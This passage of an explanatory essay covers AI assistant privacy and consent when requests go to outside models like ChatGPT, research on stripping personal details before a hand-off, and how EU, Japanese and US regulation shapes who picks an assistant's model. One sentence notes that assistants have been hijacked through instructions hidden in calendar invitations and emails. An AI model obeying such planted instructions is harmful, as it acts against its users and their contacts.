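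Green describes what such an assistant could do but presents no evidence that Siri AI sends lists of thirty facts. To find out what an assistant sends, someone has to measure its traffic.

### What a researcher saw leaving a Mac

The most detailed public measurement of Siri's traffic is *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025), which Yoav Magid of the security company Lumia presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. Magid used a Mac with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, switched on. Magid routed Siri's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that intercepts and decrypts traffic between a device and the internet. Siri would send some data only to servers with particular security certificates, so Magid used a second tool, Frida, to make Siri skip that check.

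"Hello" and a question about the time produced no traffic. "What is the weather today?" sent data to two Apple servers, one for dictation and one for search. The search server received coordinates that pinpointed the café where Magid was working and a list of the weather apps on the Mac, including one inside a Windows virtual machine. When Magid asked about email, Siri sent a list of installed email programs. Siri also sent the names of open apps and information about audio, which included the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion.

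Apple's privacy policy for Siri said that Siri would send the user's location, which is useful for a weather forecast. However, once a user had agreed to share their location, Siri attached it to every request, even when the request didn't need it.

Messages raised a more serious concern. When Magid had Siri send a WhatsApp message, Siri also sent the message's text and the recipient's phone number to the dictation server, which was not part of Private Cloud Compute. Denying Siri permission to learn from WhatsApp made no difference. Siri could still send the message when Magid blocked its connection to Apple's servers, so sharing the text with them was apparently unnecessary. Earlier that year, Apple (2025) had said that Siri did as much processing as possible on the device.

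Requests for ChatGPT went through an Apple relay instead of directly to OpenAI, even when the user had signed in to a personal or business account. According to the slides from Magid's talk, Siri also sent copies of some of these requests to its own search server. A user who named ChatGPT would have expected the request to reach OpenAI, but had little reason to expect Apple's search server to receive a copy.

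Magid reported the findings to Apple in February 2025. Apple acknowledged the issue in March and said it would work toward a fix. In July it told Magid that the behavior was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence but came from other companies' use of SiriKit. Magid then found the same behavior with iMessage, Apple's own service, and with a small test app built from Apple's documentation. These results make it hard to blame WhatsApp for misusing SiriKit.

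Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research, and pointed to SiriKit and its privacy policies for Siri (*Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling*, 2025). According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Apple says it stores the transcript of such a message only if the user has opted in to improving Siri. Magid's method can't test that claim, because it shows what leaves the device, not what happens on the server. Lumia also sells tools for monitoring this kind of traffic, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them.

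The study predates Siri AI, which has a different design, so the study's results can't be applied to the new version. As of early December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published a similar study of Siri AI, which would be valuable because the new version can use more of what is on the phone. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, points out that Siri now shares an interface with Spotlight, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri.

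Since September 14, 2026, people who turn on Apple's Siri AI have seen a screen that offers "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now", according to reports collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026). Apple collects the same types of data as before from those who agree, but now also uses them to train its language models. *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (AppleInsider, 2026) treats this as a reversal, since Apple had earlier said it didn't need customers' data for that purpose.

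### Three tests of consent

A person consents to a hand-off if they know what data will leave the assistant, know who will receive it, and can refuse without losing anything except the outside answer. If they decline to send a question to ChatGPT, for example, the rest of the assistant must work as before.

Suppose Siri asks whether to send a question about an Ethiopian menu to ChatGPT, and the user says yes. The user knows that ChatGPT will receive the question, and could have said no and still used Siri for everything else. They probably don't know that Apple adds the device type and a general location. For a question about food, their agreement is still close enough to full consent.

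The same yes would be much weaker consent if Siri had added a message from the user's friend Ana, because the user would have agreed to send a question but sent part of a conversation. A yes also has a different effect if the user has connected a ChatGPT account, because OpenAI can then save the question in their history. Someone who connected an account last year may have forgotten this. An assistant could cover both points by asking "Shall I send this and Ana's message to your ChatGPT account?", which takes only slightly longer to say than a general question about using ChatGPT.

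Suppose a user of the older Siri turned off confirmation in January because they were tired of approving recipe questions. In August, they ask what happens if they suddenly stop taking an antidepressant, and Siri may send the question to OpenAI without asking first. The user knew when they changed the setting that Siri would send some requests to ChatGPT, but they don't know that it is about to send this one. Turning confirmation back on afterwards only affects later requests.

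A standing permission like this is reasonable for requests like those the user had in mind. It would be fairer if it covered only subjects the user chose, or if it expired when the company changed the list of data it sends. Someone who turned off confirmation under the 2024 terms had read, at most, a shorter list than the December 2025 one. Siri AI avoids the problem by sending a request to ChatGPT only when the user asks.

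Other people's data are harder to deal with. If a user photographs a friend's rash and asks ChatGPT what it might be, the user passes all three tests, but the friend may not know that the photo has left the phone. Apple's measures mostly protect the person holding the device. According to *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple's camera-based search can send an image to Google when the user taps a button, and Google's privacy policies then apply. Apple hides the user's IP address, but this doesn't protect a friend whose face is in the picture.

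The user can get the friend's consent only by asking first. The assistant can't know whether the user asked, but it can reduce the harm by cropping the photo to the rash. If strangers appear in the background of a menu photo, it could blur their faces without making the answer worse. Ana's message presents the same problem in text, because she wrote it to a friend and not to OpenAI.

A guest who talks to someone else's smart speaker may not have consented to sharing their data. For example, the owner may have set up the speaker to pass hard questions to an outside model, whose provider saves them in the owner's account. A guest who asks about a pregnancy test may not know that the question will leave the house or which company will get it. They could refuse by not asking, but only if they knew the question would be sent. The owner might also find the question later in the account's history,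 which could matter more to the guest than anything the company does with it.

The owner's earlier consent doesn't cover the guest. The smart speaker could treat an unfamiliar voice as a guest's, leave the owner's account and personal context out of the request, and announce which company it is about to send the request to. The drawbacks are that the speaker would have to analyze every voice and would sometimes mistake the owner for a guest. That mistake would still be better than putting a guest's medical question in the owner's records.

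Whether people can refuse also depends on the settings a company offers. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organization could allow on-device AI features and block those that use the cloud. Apple answered that it offers no way to do this, though organizations can turn off individual features. A commenter quoted by Tsai says that iOS 27 also removed the single switch for turning off all of Apple's AI features. Both choices are still partly possible, but they take more work, so fewer people are likely to make them.

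Apple is more explicit in some other places. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* describes a permission prompt that appears before features such as generating shapes in Apple's office apps send data to Google Cloud. Users learn from the prompt where their data will go, but to judge the risk they would also need to know whether Google can read the data or only provides the servers.

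### Removing personal details before a hand-off

An assistant can also avoid some questions of consent by sending less. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, called this task privacy-conscious delegation. A small model that the user trusts stands between the user and a stronger outside model. Suppose the user says, "Write to my landlord, Mr. Petrov, and ask if I can pay the rent for 18 Mill Street two weeks late, because Northgate Dental has let me go." The system works in three steps:

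1. The trusted model writes a new request without the private details, such as "Write a polite letter asking a landlord to accept rent two weeks late after a job loss."
2. The outside model writes the letter.
3. The trusted model combines that letter with the original request and puts the names and the address back.

The researchers tested this on real ChatGPT requests that contained private details. Their best version used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the trusted model and GPT-4o-mini as the outside one. It matched the quality of the original ChatGPT answers for 85.5 percent of requests and leaked 7.5 percent of the private details. A language model judged both, and human raters agreed with its quality judgments only about two thirds of the time, so the first figure is approximate.

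Later tests with smaller trusted models were much less encouraging. *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested PAPILLON and its own method on 600 such requests, using trusted models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, which fit more easily on a phone. The outside model was GPT-4o. The table shows the share of private details that reached GPT-4o and the share of final answers at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original request.

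| Trusted model | Method | Details leaked | Answers as good as GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | PAPILLON | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 4 | P2Skill | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 | No outside model | 0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | PAPILLON | 59.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | P2Skill | 27.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No outside model | 0% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | PAPILLON | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | P2Skill | 28.3% | 60.2% |
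| Llama 3.2 | No outside model | 0% | 65.7% |

P2Skill splits a request into parts, keeps some on the device, and rewrites the rest before sending them. With Gemma 4, it leaked far less than PAPILLON but gave worse answers. With all three models, letting the small model handle the request alone gave the best answers and leaked nothing.

Small models have evidently caught up with GPT-4o on many everyday requests, so keeping these requests on the device protects privacy better than removing details from them and sending them to an outside model. Rewriting a request is worthwhile only when the outside model is much better at the task. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a stronger outside model might justify rewriting more often, particularly for hard questions.

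The answer also depends on which details are removed. A simple redactor replaces anything that looks like a name or an address with a placeholder. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) points out that such a tool protects only what it detects, so if it finds 95 percent of email addresses, the other 5 percent leak. The redactor also can't determine which details the task needs. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when they ask for a program that renames files.

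Huang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to make this distinction. During training, it got the worst possible score if it disclosed any sensitive detail the task didn't need. Otherwise, its score rose with the share of necessary details it kept and fell if it padded the request. They tested it on medical exam questions with added irrelevant private details, using Llama 3.1 to write the final answers. Llama alone got 60.7 percent right, and GPT-4o got 79.5 percent when it saw the full question. When the trained model rewrote the questions for GPT-4o, Llama got 66.7 percent right, compared with 49.2 percent using PAPILLON, which was lower than Llama's score without GPT-4o.

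On these questions, the new rewriter let through at least one unnecessary detail in 4.2 percent of cases, against 46.7 percent for PAPILLON. That measure checks for particular phrases. A language model that checked the new rewriter's requests for any way they could reveal something private found a problem in 68.4 percent of them. The rewriter also sometimes invented details, such as adding a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale.

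Most of the problems that the judge found came from harmless-looking details that identify someone in combination. Suppose a city has a million people, 1 percent of them are nurses, and 2 percent of the nurses are pregnant. "A pregnant nurse" could then be any of 200 people. If the request also mentions a hospital and a rare illness, it may describe only one person, even without a name. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, had a language model estimate the size of such groups and used the estimates to improve PAPILLON's instructions. With one small Llama model, leaks of explicit details fell from 29 to 11 percent, but with the largest Qwen model they rose from 35 to 67 percent. The researchers had not included such leaks in the score they were trying to improve.

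Unlike these rewriters, PrivScope addresses the context that an assistant adds by itself, which was Green's main concern. In the search for a dentist, it keeps the insurance number and exact address on the device and sends only a neighborhood and the kind of care. The cloud model returns a list of dentists, and software on the device compares it with the user's calendar and insurance. Seeam and colleagues tested this on 100 medical bookings. An attacker who saw what reached the cloud could recover identifying information in 23.1 percent of attempts, compared with 64.3 percent without protection. With two of the three cloud models, the assistant completed nearly as many tasks as it did without PrivScope.

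The protection added a few seconds to each request. That delay may be acceptable for booking a dentist appointment, but Amazon's engineers allow a voice assistant only a second or two for its whole reply. To save time, an assistant could protect only the requests to which it adds personal context and send others, such as a question about the capital of Peru, unchanged.

Another approach is to hide the real request among false ones. The 2025 paper *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* describes a home assistant that removes personal details from a command, mixes it with decoys, and asks a cloud model to plan all of them. With four equally believable decoys, the provider would have a one in five chance of guessing the real command. But each decoy adds to the cost, and if the decoys change daily while "warm the nursery at six" keeps returning,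 the provider can soon tell which command is real.

Apple's terms for the ChatGPT extension describe hiding the IP address but not rewriting the request. So for the letter to Mr. Petrov, Siri would presumably send OpenAI his name, the address and the former employer's name, although ChatGPT needs none of them to write the letter.

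## Who chooses the model that answers

Siri would send the letter to Mr. Petrov to OpenAI because ChatGPT is the only outside model it offers. A user who prefers Claude, or who wants the letter to stay on a computer at home, has no way to tell Siri so. Other assistants give their users more say, or less. There are five degrees of choice:

- Switching off: the user can stop the assistant from sending requests to an outside model.
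- Naming: the user can pick a model for one request, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a toast."
- Setting a default: the user decides which model or assistant answers when they name none.
- Replacing the model: the user puts another company's model behind the assistant, where it receives the assistant's instructions and tool definitions.
- Replacing the assistant: the user gives the assistant's whole place on the device, including its button, its wake word and its access to apps, to another company's assistant.

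Each step down the list usually moves more of the device's work to an outside company, but a product can offer one step without offering those above it. Android, for example, lets people make another company's app their default assistant but has no setting for running the Gemini assistant on a Claude model.

Setting a default model for answers is different from replacing the assistant's own model. Suppose Siri let a user make Claude the default for answers. A question about Ethiopian food would go to Claude, but "Text Ana that I'm late" would still go to Siri's own model, which has the tools for sending messages. If Claude replaced Siri's own model, both requests would go to Claude.

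The "Ask…" menu in the Siri app falls between naming a model and setting a default. After a user picks ChatGPT there, it answers later requests without being named again. But Mendes found that in the summer beta the choice lasted only until the app closed, which makes it closer to naming a model.

Opening a different assistant also doesn't fully replace the built-in one. An iPhone owner can set the Action button to open the ChatGPT app, but ChatGPT can't search the user's messages or act in other apps as Siri AI can.

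### Where five products stand

The table shows what each product offers its users in late 2026.

| | Switch off outside models | Name one per request | Set a default | Replace the model | Replace the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Yes | ChatGPT only | No | No | No, though in Japan the side button can open a rival |
| Alexa+ | No | No | No | No | Not on Amazon's own speakers |
| Gemini on Android | Google's own models answer | No | Yes, by choosing another assistant app | No | Partly, because rivals lack much of Gemini's access |
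| Samsung's phones with Perplexity | Yes | Yes, with "Hey Plex" | Yes | No | Partly, as on other Android phones |
| Home Assistant | Yes | Yes, with separately configured assistants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexa+ gives its users the least control over outside models, although it relies heavily on one, Claude. AWS mentions no setting that lets customers avoid Claude or require it.

Samsung announced in February 2026 that its new flagship phones would include an assistant from Perplexity, a company known for a search service that answers questions with a language model. The phones also include Google's Gemini and Samsung's own Bixby. A user can open Perplexity's assistant by saying "Hey Plex" or holding down the side button. Users can choose among these assistants, but Samsung decided which ones to offer. A competitor that wants its own wake word on the same phone needs a deal with Samsung or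 Google, no matter how many users want it.

Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling a home, offers all five degrees. The owner runs it on a small computer and chooses which model handles conversation, either a cloud model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic or one that runs in the house. The owner also selects which devices the model can see and control, and can have the program try simple commands itself before it uses a language model. But the owner has to set up the accounts, pay the model's provider, and work out why devices stop responding after an update, which few people who buy a speaker at a supermarket would accept.

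### Apple's Extensions plan

When Apple announced the ChatGPT connection in June 2024, Federighi said the company wanted to add other models later and gave Google's Gemini as an example. ChatGPT reached Siri that December with iOS 18.2, but Apple added no other outside model in 2025.

On May 5, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to let users choose among several outside models for creating and editing text and images, and that it was working on something similar for Siri, according to people with knowledge of the matter (Bloomberg Law, *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features*, 2026). The change was due in the fall, with Apple's version 27 systems.

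The report also had stronger evidence than anonymous sources, a message that Bloomberg found in test versions of the software. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* quotes it: "Extensions allow you to access generative AI capabilities from installed apps on demand." Any company could take part by supporting Extensions in its app. Users could then make that company's model the default for Writing Tools, which edits text, and Image Playground, which makes pictures.

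This plan would have let users name a model and, for some features, set a default, but it would not have let them replace Siri. Despite its title, iDrop News' *iOS 27 May Let You Choose Your Own ‘Siri Replacement’* also says that users could not replace Siri. It reports that Apple was expected to disclaim responsibility for the outside models' output and had tested connections with Google and Anthropic for at least a year.

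Apple's June 8 announcement didn't mention Extensions. Two days later, Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, asked what had happened to them. On June 14, iClarified passed on a report that the framework existed inside Apple and let users choose between Siri, ChatGPT, Gemini and other models. In September, demonstrations by the developer pdfu showed that Apple had publicly released code for connecting outside models. TechSpot's description of a settings area for choosing the model behind writing tools and image generation closely matches Bloomberg's account from May.

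By December 2026, there was good evidence that Apple had built the system but no evidence that it had decided to release it. Apple has neither confirmed the plan nor explained why the system hasn't appeared. Users of Siri AI can still choose only between Siri and ChatGPT, even after the November beta opened Siri to other companies' app actions.

### Siri AI and the European Union

In the European Union, the dispute is about replacing the assistant. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give rivals the same access to its operating system's features as its own services. If Siri AI can read messages and act in apps on an iPhone, a competing assistant must be able to do so too.

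Article 6(7) of the DMA doesn't oblige Apple to run Siri on anyone else's model. Apple could comply by giving a rival assistant equal access while Siri continued to run only on Apple's models. TechSpot, however, read the DMA as requiring a choice of models for built-in chatbots, and so expected it to push Apple into opening Siri to outside models.

Apple announced on June 8, 2026 that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with version 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple objects that regulators would make it give any assistant nearly unlimited access to the device, including the power to send messages and buy things without the user's ongoing control. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over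 18 months.

The European Commission, which enforces the law, rejected that plan. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* quotes EU officials calling it an "unacceptable 18-month exemption". A day after Apple's announcement, the Commission denied that the DMA was blocking Siri AI and said the decision was Apple's, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026). *EU says decision not to launch Siri AI in Europe is Apple's* (2026) reports that the Commission also complained that Apple had failed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

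Both sides' central claims can be true. The law allows Apple to release Siri AI only if Apple doesn't keep the access that Siri AI has to itself, and Apple chose not to release the product on that condition.

People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but not on an iPhone. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, attributes this to the Commission's decision to designate the iPhone's operating system under the DMA. The Apple Watch also lacks Siri AI in the EU, because it needs a paired iPhone that has the feature. European developers can't test Siri AI features for their iPhone apps either.

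The tone has since improved. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported on July 1 that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had spoken with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The public also put pressure on regulators. A press report quoted by Gruber (2026), a widely read Apple blogger, described hundreds of emails from consumers who blamed Brussels for denying them a new technology. Gruber considers the policy worthless to Europeans.

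In October, Apple said in a footnote to its product announcements that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). This is the latest official statement. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reports a journalist's impression from an Apple event that the outlook was better than the footnote suggested. The site guesses that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027, but neither Apple nor the Commission has given a date.

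### Rival assistants on Android

The Commission has been much more specific about Google. On July 16, 2026, it ended six months of proceedings with a binding decision on how Google must open Android to other companies' assistants. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. According to the Commission, they can install a rival assistant, but Google reserves the most useful features almost entirely for Gemini.

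The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must share free of charge. They cover four things an assistant needs:

- a way for the user to call it, by voice or by a long press on the home button
- information about what the user is doing, such as the contents of the screen
- the ability to act in apps and change the phone's settings
- enough of the phone's computing power, including the use of Google's on-device models

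The user must consent before an assistant gets any of these features. Google may also require certification for five of the more sensitive ones, such as operating apps on the user's behalf.

Google can't require a rival to be the user's default assistant before giving it access. By August 1, 2028, it must also let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so someone could call one assistant for cooking and another for work. The default would then matter less, because calling another assistant would take no more effort than saying "Hey Google". Google must meet the other requirements by August 1, 2027.

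According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that proceedings of this kind specify what a company must do and can't lead to fines. A fine would require a separate investigation.

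The Commission's treatment of Google gives Apple some support. Gemini keeps its privileged access for another year while its rivals wait, which is similar to the head start Apple wanted for Siri AI. The Commission could answer that Gemini was already on people's phones, whereas Apple was asking to launch a new product with an advantage the law forbids.

Certification is also a change of approach. In an earlier decision about the iPhone, the Commission held that a gatekeeper must not decide which outside companies benefit from access, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026). Apple is fighting that decision and a related one in court, MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports. If Google may vet assistants before they can act in other apps, Apple has a stronger case for doing the same, and a settlement over Siri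 AI could include similar vetting.

### Japan's side button and xAI's lawsuit

A law on competition in smartphone software took full effect in Japan in December 2025, and Apple responded in iOS 26.2 by letting users there set the iPhone's side button to open another company's voice assistant. iDrop News explains that Apple's Extensions plan wouldn't let people replace Siri, and mentions Japan as the exception. The change gives a rival assistant the most convenient way of opening Siri, but not Siri's access to personal content and other apps. It matches only one of the things the EU wants opened on Android, the long press on the home button.

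In the United States, the dispute is over which companies can integrate their models with Siri at all. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, X and xAI claim that the ChatGPT integration is exclusive and breaks federal competition law. They put Apple's share of the American smartphone market at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80 percent. xAI says Apple refused its request for an integration. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), Apple and OpenAI reply that no exclusivity deal prevents Apple from adding other chatbots.

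In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* reports that the judge warned the ruling was not a judgment on the merits. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reports that the court put the case on a four-week trial schedule starting October 19, 2026. Courts often move such dates, and it is unclear whether a trial took place then.

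ChatGPT has been the only outside model in Siri for two years, which helps xAI's case. But a company can ordinarily choose a single partner legally, so xAI would have to show that the arrangement harmed competition. Even a complete victory might not help users much, because a court could grant the damages and the end to the alleged scheme that xAI wants without giving users a choice of models.

### The argument for a default that users set

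These disputes concern what companies owe one another. The argument for letting users set the default themselves has three premises:

1. Most use goes to the default.
2. The company that controls the device has interests of its own in what the default is.
3. Users' needs differ, so no single default suits everyone.

If all three are true, a company that picks the default for everyone decides most of what people use, partly for its own benefit, and chooses wrongly for many of them. The argument also holds only if users can choose reasonably well and letting them choose does no serious harm. The platforms mainly dispute these last two conditions, citing privacy, security and blame for bad answers.

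### How much use follows the default

Web search offers the best evidence on defaults. The judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google found in 2024 that about half of all American searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing got 80 percent of searches. These figures don't show that defaults caused the use, because many people who search with Google through a default would have picked it anyway, and people who dislike Bing may avoid Edge.

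Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a field experiment on American desktop users to distinguish between these explanations. They required some Google users to actively choose a search engine, which raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. They offered to pay others to use Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterward. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users never changed it back.

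Defaults work mostly because people don't think about the choice and don't know the alternative. The effort of changing a setting evidently matters much less. The researchers estimate that correcting users' beliefs and removing all obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, a substantial gain that would still leave Google far ahead.

A default assistant is probably harder to replace than a default search engine in some ways. Someone who switches from Siri to an assistant that can't read their calendar loses functions they use every day, whereas someone who switches from Google to Bing can still search for anything. An assistant that remembers past conversations also becomes harder to leave over time. Drivers can't easily open another app, so their requests go to whichever assistant answers to the wake word.

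Chatbots have attracted users without being anyone's default. If OpenAI has 80 percent of the chatbot market, as xAI alleges, a Siri connection that people have to turn on is probably not the main reason, since ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot before Apple added it to Siri. People also seem willing to use several chatbots, whereas few use more than one search engine.

The premise therefore holds best for casual spoken requests, which people make without thinking about models, and is weaker for long or important tasks, for which many people will open the app they prefer. The experiment also suggests that a new menu in the iPhone's settings would change little by itself. Letting people try another model for two weeks would probably do more. The older Siri's suggestions to use ChatGPT gave people some exposure of this kind, but Siri AI has apparently dropped them.

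The privacy objection is that if most requests go to the default model, changing the default sends most of what a person says to a different company. As with turning off confirmation, the user may have forgotten the setting by the time they ask about something private.

Much of that risk would go away if users could make an outside model the default for general questions only, while Siri kept its own model for anything that draws on messages, health data or the calendar. Choosing the model would also give some users more privacy. Home Assistant users can pick a model that sends nothing outside the house, which neither Apple nor Amazon offers for every request.

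### What the owner wants, and who should check rivals

The company that controls a phone or assistant can have a financial interest in which model answers. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that people generally carry only one phone, so companies can reach them only through whoever controls its operating system. Google controls Android and sells Gemini. Amazon makes the Nova models and also decides how often Alexa+ uses Claude instead. The default can be worth money even to a company without a competing model. The Commission's decision leaves phone makers free to set default apps and earn money from those placements, so the default on a Samsung phone may depend on which company paid.

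An assistant's owner often shares its users' interests. Apple loses customers if Siri gives poor answers, and it loses sales by refusing to launch Siri AI in the EU. Schwuchow reports that the HomeView, Apple's new tablet with a speaker, isn't on sale there. Apple may accept this loss because it sincerely considers the EU's terms dangerous, or because it values exclusive access to the iPhone more than a year of European sales. mobiFlip suspects that Siri AI wasn't ready and lacked many languages, and that the EU was a convenient excuse. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

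Apple's security objection is serious whatever its motive. Researchers have already hijacked assistants through instructions hidden in calendar invitations and emails. Users can compare two assistants' answers but have no practical way to compare their resistance to such attacks. A bad choice can also hurt people who had no say in it, such as contacts whose messages the assistant reads.

The best reply is to set stricter conditions for permissions that let an assistant do more harm. Answering a general question needs no access to the device. Reading one calendar could require the user's consent. Sending messages or making purchases could require consent, an outside security test and confirmation of each action.

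The Android decision does some of this. Any assistant can ask the user for permission to use the home button or the microphone. Google may reserve the five sensitive features for assistants certified to meet standards of privacy, security and integrity:

- operating apps in the background as a person would
- performing actions that apps offer to assistants
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
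- making suggestions based on what the user is doing

Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and accept applications from May 1, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The list surprisingly omits the continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen, although a hostile assistant could learn a great deal from it. Google must offer that stream to rivals under the same consent and awareness rules as its own services, so the protection depends heavily on users understanding what they agree to.

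The Commission says that independent bodies, as well as Google, will certify assistants for graded permissions. *Keeping the Gate* points out that Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints whoever hears appeals. Google can also suspend a rival temporarily if it has consistent evidence of harm to users. Some criteria are vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and a company with a competing product could apply them more strictly to a strong rival than to a weak one.

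A certifier that neither Google nor Apple appoints would be better. It would require every assistant, including Gemini and Siri AI, to withstand a published set of attacks, and regulators could then compare the results. An emergency power to suspend an assistant is still worth having, because a hijacked one can do a lot of damage in the days an outside body might need to decide.

Apple's proposal weakens its broader warning. Apple designed the Trusted System Agent to give rival assistants Siri AI's capabilities safely, so by its own account the problem has a solution. The remaining dispute is over how long rivals should have to wait and who controls the intermediary. An 18-month delay might be reasonable for an assistant that can empty a bank account, but it is harder to justify for a default that only answers questions, since Siri already sends such questions to ChatGPT.

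### Different needs, and who gets the blame

Reader comments under MacRumors' report on the Extensions plan show that people want different things from the model that answers them. In the most popular comment, a reader asks for an option to do everything on the device, even if some features stop working. Another reader leans toward Claude for vaguely ethical reasons but already pays for Perplexity. If Apple chose one model for everybody, it could disappoint both readers even if the model were excellent.

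Needs also differ between requests. A person may want a fast answer about the weather and a careful one about a contract, but a fixed default would send both to the same model. Amazon can argue that its silent routing serves people better because it chooses a model for each request. Research on routing only modestly supports this argument, and automatic routing can be combined with user choice. A user could rule out certain companies, or insist that health questions stay on the device, and let the assistant choose among the remaining models.

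On a shared speaker, "the user's default" has no clear meaning if one parent prefers Claude, the other prefers Gemini, and a child wants help with homework. The speaker could recognize each voice and apply that person's setting, with a parent choosing for the child. It would need a household default for voices it didn't recognize.

Platforms also worry about being blamed when a user's chosen model fails. If Siri passes on a dangerous answer about medicine, many people will attribute it to Siri. The problem gets worse when the outside model replaces Siri's own. Suppose a user installs a cheap model and asks it to tell dinner guests about a new time, but it messages the wrong group. The fault could lie in the model, in Apple's instructions to it, or in the messaging app. Apple would probably get the support call in any case, and it can't test every model with every app.

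The platform can identify the source of a spoken answer by naming the company or by giving each outside model its own voice, as Apple reportedly planned to. A disclaimer in the settings is less effective because few users will remember it when they hear an answer. Apple can reasonably require a model to pass tests with Siri's tools before users can choose it to carry out actions. A model that failed could still answer general questions.

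These objections justify conditions on replacing Siri or the model behind it, since either change would give another company's software power over messages and apps. But they do little to explain why a user who can send a question to ChatGPT can't send the same question to Claude. Apple would need to vet another company, negotiate another contract and support another partner. That takes real effort, but it is ordinary business, and Apple has already done it once.
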